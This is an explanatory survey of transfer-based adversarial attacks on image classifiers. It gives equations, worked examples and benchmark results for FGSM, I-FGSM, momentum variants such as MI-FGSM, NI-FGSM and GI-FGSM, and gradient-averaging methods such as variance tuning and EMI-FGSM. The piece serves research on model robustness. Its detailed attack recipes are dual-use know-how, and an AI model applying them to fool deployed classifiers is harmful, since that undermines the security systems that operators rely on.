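# How momentum, input averaging, multi-layer attacks and feature blending help adversarial examples transfer between models

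## What is a transfer attack, and why does the plain iterative version transfer badly?

An adversarial example is an input with a slight change that fools a machine-learning model but would not fool a person. A transfer attack targets a victim model that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker computes the change on a surrogate model, whose internals they can access, and then gives the altered input to the victim. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made on the surrogate also fool victims.

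Transfer attacks are possible because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described it as already known that classifiers with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. This is a practical security concern because, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, the attacker sends no trial queries to the victim model, so the model's operator has no series of suspicious requests to flag.

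### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A colour image is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers, usually between 0 and 255. A classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called intermediate features. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

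The loss measures how wrong that answer is. Attacks on classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.02 when that probability is 0.98 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

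To decide how to change the image, the attacker computes the input gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. A single backward pass computes every entry, but it requires the network's weights. An attacker who lacks the victim's weights therefore has to use the gradient of a surrogate model.

The perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the image. Most papers let it move each pixel value by at most ε in either direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε of at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, because people perceive such perturbations as slight noise if they notice them at all. On a 0–1 scale, the same limit is 16/255, and it has become the customary setting for transfer attacks. A much smaller perturbation can be enough when the attacker has access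 to the victim model itself. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that the classifier VGG-19 recognises with 98% confidence but misclassifies after a perturbation of no more than 4/255.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder to achieve on a victim model. The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class.

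### One step and many steps

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Write x for the original image, y for its true class, L for the loss and ∇ₓL for the input gradient. The adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative entry into −1, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, regardless of the size of its gradient entry.

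Under a per-pixel limit, the best step uses only the signs of the gradient entries and ignores their sizes. If the loss is linear near x, a perturbation δ raises it by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for value i. Each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. A step proportional to the gradient would leave most δᵢ short of the limit.

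Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why tiny changes have such large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation that matches the signs of the weights shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have size 0.01 and each value changes by 0.01, the output moves by about 15. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically move the output by about 0.04.

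Real networks are not that linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that they are linear enough for this reasoning to hold, and its main evidence was FGSM's success. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by tracing where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The original image and its FGSM example lay on different pieces, and the network was significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. FGSM may still work well, but it extrapolates a gradient far beyond the region where that gradient is accurate.

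The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* as the "basic iterative method", and later papers call it I-FGSM. Starting from x′₀ = x, it repeats

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y)) }

for T steps of size α. The clipping pulls any value that has strayed back into range. For one pixel value the exact rule is min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)). With ε = 16, a value that started at 100 has to stay between 84 and 116, and a value that started at 250 cannot rise above 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 16, twenty steps, so a pixel value that kept moving one way would overshoot without clipping. Most later work sets α = ε/T. The steps then cannot add up to more than ε, and clipping only has to keep the values valid as an image.

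Either attack becomes targeted if the attacker replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class.

### Underfitting and overfitting

I-FGSM is far stronger than FGSM against the model whose gradients it uses, but often weaker against other models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported this early on in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They made adversarial examples at ε = 16 on one Inception v3 network, kept those that fooled it, and tried them on a second Inception v3 that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Of these, 56% of the FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 46% of the I-FGSM examples. An iterative attack aimed at the class the surrogate rated least likely fooled the surrogate almost every time, but only 13% of its examples fooled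 the second network. The researchers suggested that iterative methods overfit to the particular weights of one network, but did not test this.

Part of that first gap comes from counting only the images that fooled the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every altered image, the second network's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM had fooled the surrogate more often, so although a smaller share of its successes transferred, the total was almost the same. The least-likely-class attack still reached only 32%.

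In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) argue that FGSM and I-FGSM fail in opposite ways. FGSM relies on the straight-line assumption, which fails for large perturbations, so its examples "underfit" the surrogate and often do not fool even that model. I-FGSM greedily follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and easily ends in a poor local maximum, where the surrogate's loss is higher than anywhere close by for reasons peculiar to that network, so its examples "overfit". In model training, a model overfits if it matches accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. Here the image corresponds to the model, the surrogate to the training data, and the victims to the new data.

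Dong and colleagues' measurements fit the account fairly well. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all of their models classified correctly, so the attack caused every error. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and three undefended victims on 25 to 28%. I-FGSM with ten steps fooled the surrogate on every image but the same victims on only 16 to 23%. I-FGSM's success on the victims gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. However, I-FGSM did better than FGSM in two of the twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different undefended victim in their main experiment, both with Inception v3 as the victim.

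The decline begins within the first few steps. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with one to five steps and the same total allowance. Two steps were enough to fool the surrogate on every image, but with four or more, the examples transferred worse than those of one-step FGSM. Since only the directions of the steps differed between runs, Zhang and colleagues proposed that directions computed close to the original image transfer better than those computed further away. Their first test gave this idea only weak support. Giving the early steps more weight raised success on victims by just under 3% on average, and the attack still transferred worse than FGSM.

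*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and also found that I-FGSM usually transfers better with fewer steps. A larger ε helped, and untargeted attacks transferred far more often than targeted ones. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the team FatFingers describe ten-step targeted attacks from a single surrogate that lowered other models' accuracy but almost never produced the chosen class. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that more steps also reduce transfer between models that combine sound and video.

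The number of steps can therefore decide which attack looks better in a comparison. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps for every attack, since at a single step count one attack may not yet have converged while another has already begun to overfit.

### A common yardstick

Papers on transfer attacks use different surrogates, victims and step counts, so their results are hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran a large number of published attacks under one set of conditions. They used 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible dataset and ε = 16/255. Untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks took 300 steps. Unless they note otherwise, the surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image.

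Seven of the twelve victim models have no defence: three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which relate patches of the image to one another. The other five have defences. One uses adversarial training, so its training data included adversarial examples. Another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The remaining three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are designed to remove the perturbation from the image before classifying it.

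Wang and colleagues include the surrogate in their published averages, which adds a near-certain success to the score of every iterative attack. The table gives their success rates for FGSM and I-FGSM, along with separate averages calculated from their per-model figures.

| Models in the average | FGSM (%) | I-FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 surrogate alone | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| Seven undefended victims | 28.5 | 19.6 |
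| Five defended victims | 28.9 | 24.6 |
| All twelve victims | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| Published average, surrogate included | 30.3 | 27.7 |

I-FGSM trails FGSM by less than three points in the published averages, which include the surrogate, but by seven points on the victims alone. Including the surrogate distorts comparisons among iterative attacks less, because nearly all of them fool it almost every time. It still raises the averages of weak attacks more than those of strong ones, adding about six points for an attack that fools 20% of victims and about one and a half for one that fools 80%.

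The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, whether or not the perturbation caused the error, which makes the rates for defended victims harder to interpret. On the adversarially trained model, FGSM scores 40.0% and I-FGSM 39.7%. Under randomised smoothing, they score 26.8% and 26.2%. These similar rates suggest that the defended models would have misclassified many of the images without any perturbation. Defences of this sort tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

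Wang and colleagues normally use the momentum version of I-FGSM as the base for attacks that transform the input or change the objective, so the fair comparison for those attacks is with the momentum attack's score.

Zhao and colleagues sort iterative transfer attacks by which part of the I-FGSM calculation they alter: the gradient, the input, the loss or the surrogate model. Momentum alters the gradient by stepping along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. Input averaging alters the input by averaging the gradients at several noisy or transformed copies of the image. Multi-layer attacks mostly alter the loss by building it from features or gradients in several layers of the surrogate. Feature blending alters the surrogate's forward pass by mixing benign features into the adversarial ones.

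## How does momentum change the attack, and how much does it help?

Momentum is a running sum of past gradients. Boris Polyak proposed it in 1964 to speed up iterative methods in numerical optimisation, and it is now common in training neural networks. Dong and colleagues applied it to transfer attacks in the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM.

### The algorithm

The attack starts with the original image, x′₀ = x, an empty sum, g₀ = 0, and the step size α = ε/T. At each step it computes the input gradient on the surrogate, as I-FGSM does, and then updates the sum and the image:

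gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y)‖₁

x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Dividing by the norm gives every gradient the same overall weight in the running sum. I-FGSM does not need this step because it uses only the sign of each gradient, so the gradient's size has no effect. In a running sum, size matters, and Dong and colleagues noticed that it varies from step to step. The cross-entropy loss makes large variation likely because, other things being equal, its gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the true class. That factor is 0.02 when the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 98%, and 0.99 once the attack has pushed that probability down to 1%. Without the division, a late gradient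 could outweigh the first one by about fifty to one, and the sum would retain almost nothing from the start of the attack.

A single pixel value shows what the sum does. Suppose its normalised gradients over four steps are +0.5, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. (Real entries are far smaller, but only their relative sizes matter here.)

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM moves | Sum with μ = 1 | MI-FGSM moves | Sum with μ = 0.5 | MI-FGSM moves |
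|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +α | 0.5 | +α | 0.5 | +α |
| 2 | −0.3 | −α | 0.2 | +α | −0.05 | −α |
| 3 | +0.1 | +α | 0.3 | +α | 0.075 | +α |
| 4 | −0.2 | −α | 0.1 | +α | −0.1625 | −α |

I-FGSM goes back and forth and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the large first gradient keeps the sum positive, so all four steps go in the same direction and the value moves by 4α. With μ = 0.5, the first gradient fades too quickly to outweigh the second, so the steps cancel again.

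A gradient from k steps ago enters the sum with weight μᵏ. At μ = 0 only the latest gradient counts, and the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 1 all gradients have equal weight. Above 1, old gradients count for more than new ones, and if μ is large enough, all T steps follow the signs of the first gradient and produce the FGSM example. Changing the decay factor therefore moves the attack between I-FGSM and FGSM, and momentum is useful only if some intermediate μ gives examples that transfer better than those from either method.

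### The original experiments

Adding momentum to I-FGSM, which gives MI-FGSM, made its adversarial examples transfer better. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, Dong and colleagues measured success rates of 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM, using ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks in all twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different undefended victim, and in ten of them it more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate. It still fooled the surrogate almost every time. Momentum also helped when they attacked three surrogates at once, raising success on Inception v3, the model they had left out, from 72.1% to 87.9%. Using momentum and several surrogates, the team won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the NIPS conference in 2017.

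They then varied the settings one at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Success on the victims rose as μ went from 0 towards 1 and fell again between 1 and 2. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) repeated this test with VGG-16 as the surrogate and found that a μ of 1.0 or 1.2 worked best for most momentum attacks. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps to ten, MI-FGSM's success on the victims stayed high, while I-FGSM's fell. When they raised ε, MI-FGSM's success rate rose faster than those of FGSM and I-FGSM, so it needs a smaller perturbation to reach a given success rate.

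Momentum slows the drop in transfer success as steps are added, but does not seem to stop it. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested attacks of up to twenty steps with the same surrogate and the same victim, Inception v4. They found that success also fell with more steps for MI-FGSM, the momentum attack.

### Variants that change how momentum works

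In 1983 Yurii Nesterov modified Polyak's method to compute the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the search. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) built this into an attack called NI-FGSM, which takes the gradient at x′ₜ + α · μ · gₜ instead of x′ₜ and otherwise follows MI-FGSM. The attack can then adjust to a change in slope before reaching it. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps, between four and sixteen.

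Taken literally, though, the formula produces almost no look-ahead. The absolute values of a normalised gradient's 150,528 entries add up to 1, so they average about 0.000007. Even after nine identical gradients, the look-ahead would shift a typical pixel value by only about 0.0001 on the 0–255 scale. It can matter only if the attacker's code scales the gradients up, for instance by dividing by the average absolute value of the entries instead of their sum. That choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, because multiplying every gradient by the same positive constant changes no signs. Two implementations of NI-FGSM could differ substantially for this reason, and independent results do vary. In Yin and colleagues' test with four surrogates and three adversarially trained victims, NI-FGSM averaged 37.1% and MI-FGSM 39.5%.

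MI-FGSM starts with an empty gradient sum, so its first step is the same as I-FGSM's and its second uses only two gradients. GI-FGSM, from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), fills the sum before the real attack begins. It runs the attack for five trial steps, keeps the accumulated sum, and then restarts from the original image with that sum. The trial steps are ten times the normal size. In a ten-step attack, each one can move a pixel value by the full ε, so the trial run samples gradients from across the permitted range. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, GI-FGSM raised success on Inception v4 from 44.4% to 54.1%. On three adversarially trained victim models, it changed the success rates by at most one percentage point.

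The trial run increases the number of gradient computations from ten to fifteen, but the extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain. In tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang, MI-FGSM averaged 56.7% at its best settings, with up to twenty steps allowed, and 60.7% at its default settings with the pre-computed start. The same start slightly lowered NI-FGSM's score, from 57.4% to 56.9%, although Wang, Chen and colleagues had found that it helped NI-FGSM with all four of their surrogates.

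Other variants drop the sign function. Several borrow from Adam, a popular algorithm for training networks, which keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, entry by entry, so that entries with persistently small gradients still make progress. Yin and colleagues point out that dividing an entry by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged, so an attack that then takes signs is equivalent to MI-FGSM. Their own version, AI-FGM, keeps the sizes of the entries, takes progressively smaller steps and clips any change that exceeds ε. For examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, it raised the success rate from 54.3% to 60.7%. With the other three surrogates, it raised success on undefended victims by one to four points. It worked best when both averages discounted earlier values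 very little, which fits the finding that μ should be about 1.

AI-FGTM, from *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020), also builds on Adam but passes the result through the tanh function. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so a pixel value with a weak or contradictory gradient moves only a little, where the sign function would move it a full step. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this makes the perturbation smaller. AdaMSI-FGM replaces the sign function with adaptive step sizes and lets the decay factor rise and fall during the attack. This is meant to make the attack converge, since steps of a fixed size keep overshooting the maximum.

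Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, return to that problem with AdaMI. The "matrix" is a list of scaling factors, one for each pixel value. AdaMI keeps a running average vₜ of the squared entries of the momentum sum, where Adam would average the squared gradients, and moves each value in proportion to

gₜ₊₁ / √vₜ₊₁.

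If the average has no memory, vₜ₊₁ is the square of gₜ₊₁, the fraction equals the sign of gₜ₊₁, and AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM. With memory, the step for a pixel value is small whenever its current momentum is small compared with its past momentum. The step size also shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the number of steps in advance.

Tao and colleagues prove that the loss at the average of AdaMI's successive images approaches the highest possible value. The proof assumes that the loss is concave over the permitted range and that the decay factor shrinks towards zero. A concave loss has no poor local maxima, so the theorem cannot explain how momentum would escape one. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8/255, AdaMI's success rate was 38.4% on Inception v3 and 28.0% on the Swin transformer, compared with 36.8% and 26.0% for MI-FGSM.

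### The variants under equal conditions

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested all of these except AI-FGM and AdaMI. The last two columns again leave the surrogate out.

| Attack | What it changes | Published average (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) | Five defended victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | no momentum | 27.7 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| AI-FGTM | Adam and tanh | 36.3 | 31.5 | 30.2 |
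| MI-FGSM | running sum of gradients | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | adaptive steps and decay factor | 39.9 | 37.7 | 31.0 |
| NI-FGSM | look-ahead | 40.0 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| GI-FGSM | pre-computed starting sum | 44.7 | 44.2 | 34.5 |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM raises its success rate against the undefended victims by about fifteen points. Of the refinements, only the pre-computed start adds much more, about ten points. The look-ahead and AdaMSI-FGM add a little over three each, and AI-FGTM loses almost three. The small gains may disappear when the attacks are combined with other methods. When Wang, Chen and colleagues added input transformations, NI-FGSM, which uses the look-ahead, fell slightly behind MI-FGSM. Attacks that also sample gradients near the current image, such as variance tuning and EMI-FGSM, have published average success rates above 50%.

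Momentum's fifteen-point advantage depends heavily on the number of steps. Ten steps is well past the best number for I-FGSM. In Zhang, Yao and Wang's comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images, tuning raised I-FGSM's average from 36.1% at the default settings to 51.6%, but raised MI-FGSM's only from 55.6% to 56.7%. This cut momentum's lead from 19.5 points to 5.1. Much of momentum's benefit is therefore that it makes the attack less sensitive to a badly chosen step count. This is still useful, because an attacker who cannot test the victim has no direct way to find the best number of steps.

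### Why it helps

Dong and colleagues argued that momentum helps mainly because it steadies the direction of the steps, and because the steadier direction carries the image out of the poor local maxima that trap I-FGSM. Lin and colleagues added that the look-ahead helps the image escape these maxima faster.

Momentum does make the attack's direction steadier. Dong and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. Wang, Chen and colleagues found almost no similarity between the raw gradients at different steps, but a rapidly growing similarity between the running sums. Some of this similarity is arithmetic, because each running sum contains the previous one. Even if ten gradients were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between the sum of all ten and the sum of the first nine would be √(9/10),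 or about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. High similarity therefore does not show that the attack has found a direction other models share.

GI-FGSM provides better evidence, because it steadies the early steps and does transfer better. In MI-FGSM, the cosine similarity between the gradient sums after steps 1 and 3 was nearly 0.3 lower than between those after steps 8 and 10. GI-FGSM's trial run cut that difference to under 0.1. The trial run also gathered gradients from much further away, so the gain cannot be attributed to steadiness alone.

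Nobody in these studies located a poor local maximum or observed an attack leaving one. Dong and colleagues inferred that momentum helps attacks escape because MI-FGSM kept its success as the number of steps increased. One result from Zhang, Yao and Wang fits this explanation badly. They gave MI-FGSM exponentially shrinking step sizes, so that the first step used about 63% of the total allowance and the last five used almost none. Success rose from 55.6% to 59.9%, even though an attack that barely moves after its first few steps has little opportunity to escape a local maximum. This result agrees with the earlier proposal that directions computed close to the original image transfer best, and momentum with μ = 1 keeps those early directions at full weight until the end.

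Faster convergence is the weakest of the proposed reasons, although Wang and colleagues list the link between faster convergence and better transfer among the lessons of their benchmark. Their own results give it mixed support. AI-FGTM was designed to reach a higher loss within ten steps, yet it scores below MI-FGSM, though its smaller perturbations may account for some of the shortfall. Tao and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They tested APGD, which adjusts its step size to its progress, and AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks for testing whether a model's defences hold. Neither relies on MI-FGSM's running sum of gradients. When adversarial examples made on ResNet-34 were tested on Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded on 20.6% of images, AutoAttack on 20.7% and APGD on 20.8%, compared with 36.8% for MI-FGSM. All four fooled the surrogate on at least 99.6% of images, so a better optimiser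 could hardly have improved the results there. AdaMI raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM did, but gained only one or two points on most victims. Tao and colleagues accept that transfer depends on more than how well the attack optimises.

Dong and colleagues also mentioned that momentum may help simply because steady steps produce a larger perturbation overall, and larger perturbations transfer better. In the example above, I-FGSM left the pixel value unchanged while MI-FGSM moved it by 4α, although both had the same limit. Tao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of altered images differs statistically from the originals, was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues also ran tests with a limit on the total length of the perturbation, but these don't show whether size explains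 the improvement. Momentum raised the success rate from 65.3% to 89.7% on Inception v3 with six other models as surrogates, but steps that zigzag still end up short of such a limit. A fair test would compare perturbations of equal final size.

The choice of gradients to add up seems to matter more than the rule for turning the sum into a step. Zhang, Yao and Wang replaced GI-FGSM's five trial steps with gradients from five random points around the original image. This raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 60.7% to 64.4% with the same number of extra gradients.

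## What does averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input do?

Momentum adds up gradients from successive steps of an attack. An attacker can also average gradients within a single step, computing them at several copies of the current image with random noise added. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built an attack on this idea in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Earlier work on "shattered gradients" had found that the gradient of a well-trained network can be very noisy. Because two accurate classifiers must broadly agree on which images belong to which class, Wu and colleagues supposed that the broad slope of the loss is similar in the surrogate and the victim, while the small fluctuations are specific to each network and hinder transfer.

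### The variance-reduced attack

The attack replaces the loss with its average under Gaussian noise:

L_σ(x′) = E[L(x′ + ξ, y)], with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

E stands for the expected value, and σ is the typical size of the noise on each pixel value. The attacker looks for the image within ε of the original that makes this smoothed loss as high as possible. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step can estimate it from m noisy copies:

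ḡₜ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x′ₜ + ξᵢ, y)

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ₜ + α · sign(ḡₜ) }

The attack draws fresh noise at every step and uses it only to compute the gradient, so none of it stays in the adversarial example. Each copy requires one gradient computation. Wu and colleagues mostly used 20 copies and σ = 15 on the 0–255 scale.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number x and the loss is x + 0.2 sin(20x), a steady rise with a ripple on top. The gradient, 1 + 4 cos(20x), swings between −3 and 5 and is negative over 42% of the line, although the loss rises overall. An attack that starts at x = 0 and climbs in small steps gets stuck at the first peak, near x = 0.09.

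Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves a straight line unchanged and multiplies the height of a wave of frequency ω by e^(−ω²σ²/2). With ω = 20 and σ = 0.1, the factor is e^−2, or about 0.135. The averaged gradient is 1 + 0.54 cos(20x), which stays between about 0.46 and 1.54. Because it is always positive, the averaged function has no local maxima. A wave ten times as long would keep 98% of its height. Averaging removes fine ripples and keeps the broad shape, which helps transfer if the victim model shares the broad shape but not the ripples.

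These figures assume infinitely many copies. The gradient at one noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the average over m copies has an error of about 2.8/√m. With 20 copies the error is about 0.6, which is larger than the averaged gradient at its lowest point. At that point, averaging 20 copies would give the wrong sign about 23% of the time, and averaging 100 copies about 5%. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

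More noise always helps in this example because the underlying trend is a straight line. The loss of a real network curves, so very wide noise averages away slopes that the attack needs. Wu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often on victim models at a σ of about 15 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and about 20 with DenseNet-161.

### The original experiments

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, averaging raised success from 85.9% to 97.6% for examples made on a ResNet-20 and tested on a DenseNet, and from 92.9% to 99.0% in the opposite direction. With LeNet, a much less accurate network, as the surrogate, success on the ResNet-20 rose only from 30.8% to 31.7%. Smoothing a surrogate's loss evidently does little if its broad shape differs from the victim's. However, the averaged attack used 100 gradients per image in these runs, while the plain attack used only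 five.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared a plain attack of 100 steps with an averaged attack of five steps and 20 noisy copies per step, so both used 100 gradients. The averaged attack had a higher success rate in all twenty pairings of a surrogate with a victim, by 19 to 33 percentage points in eighteen of them. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 80.6%. The two smaller gains were between VGG networks, where the plain attack's success rate already exceeded 90%.

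Wu and colleagues' other results suggest that 100 steps were not a handicap, although I-FGSM often transfers worse with more steps. In an experiment that included two of the same pairings, five plain steps did worse than 100, with 58.7% against 62.2% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and 15.9% against 24.1% from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121.

They also tested the explanation. Over 5,000 images, the surrogate's averaged gradient was closer in direction to the victim's gradient than its raw gradient was, and the similarity kept rising with the number of copies. For one image, they split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small move along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not change its prediction. A test on one image proves little alone, but together the two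 results are more direct evidence for this explanation than anyone has offered for the claim that momentum helps attacks escape local maxima.

If averaging helps by removing gradient noise, it should do little for a surrogate whose gradients are already steady. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports this for gradients averaged over randomly resized copies. Adversarially trained surrogates tend to have little gradient noise to remove, so the randomness from resizing can outweigh the benefit of averaging.

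### The smoothing theorem

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, prove that noise limits how fast the averaged gradient can change. Suppose the surrogate's loss never rises by more than I per unit of distance. If the attacker averages the gradient over Gaussian noise of size σ, the result changes by at most

I · √(2/π) / σ

per unit of distance. The theorem as printed has σ² in place of σ, but the last integral in the proof gives σ when worked through. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) likewise cites a bound that falls in proportion to 1/σ. The difference matters at σ = 15, where the printed version would promise fifteen times too much smoothness.

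The limit exists because neighbouring images have overlapping clouds of noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) bounds the gap between the averaged gradients at two points by I times the total difference between the two noise densities. If the points are close together compared with σ, the densities nearly coincide, and both averages cover almost the same images. Wider noise gives more overlap. The bound holds even if the raw gradient jumps between the two points.

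In the one-dimensional example, I is 5 and σ is 0.1, so the theorem caps the averaged gradient's rate of change at 40. The actual maximum is about 11, compared with 80 for the raw gradient.

Yun and colleagues extend the result to any noise with a smooth density g. The bound becomes I · A, where A measures how much g rises and falls in total. For the proof to work, A has to be the integral of the absolute slope of g, because rises and falls would otherwise cancel. They could not establish that all the image transformations they studied meet the smoothness condition.

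The theorem describes the exact average, but an estimate from 20 copies can still jump between steps because each step draws new noise. The theorem also concerns only the surrogate, so experiments are needed to test whether a smoother gradient transfers better. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Yun and colleagues found that attacks whose gradients changed less from step to step tended to transfer better. However, the attack that included Gaussian noise had the steadiest gradients but transferred slightly less well than one of their mixtures of image transformations. They concluded that other factors probably matter too.

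### Three ways to choose the nearby points

Variance tuning, from Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, combines sampling with momentum. It defines the "gradient variance" of an image as

V(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x + rᵢ, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y),

where each entry of rᵢ is uniform noise between −βε and βε. This is a difference between two gradients, and not a variance in the statistical sense. The attack corrects the current gradient with the value from the previous step:

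gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y) + V(x′ₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y) + V(x′ₜ₋₁)‖₁

The first step has no correction. With N = 20, each step needs 21 gradients, one at the current image and 20 around it.

Without the one-step lag, the raw gradient would cancel and leave only the average over the neighbours, which is Wu and colleagues' method with uniform noise. The two methods are close even with the lag. If μ = 1 and we ignore the division by the norm, the raw gradients from earlier steps cancel in the running sum, leaving the neighbourhood average at every earlier image plus the raw gradient at the current one.

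With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception v4, and from 13.1% to 32.8% on an adversarially trained Inception v3. Even a narrow neighbourhood (β = 0.2) helped markedly. Success on undefended models peaked at β = 1.5, where the noise can change a pixel value by up to 24, more than the attack is allowed to change it.

EMI-FGSM, from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, samples along a line instead:

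ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x′ₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁, y)

The coefficients cᵢ are eleven evenly spaced numbers from −7 to 7, so the points lie on both sides of the current image along the direction of the previous averaged gradient. Their distance from the image depends on how the code scales the gradient, as with NI-FGSM's look-ahead. The momentum sum then uses ḡₜ instead of the raw gradient. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 72.7% of the time on Inception v4, compared with 44.5% for MI-FGSM.

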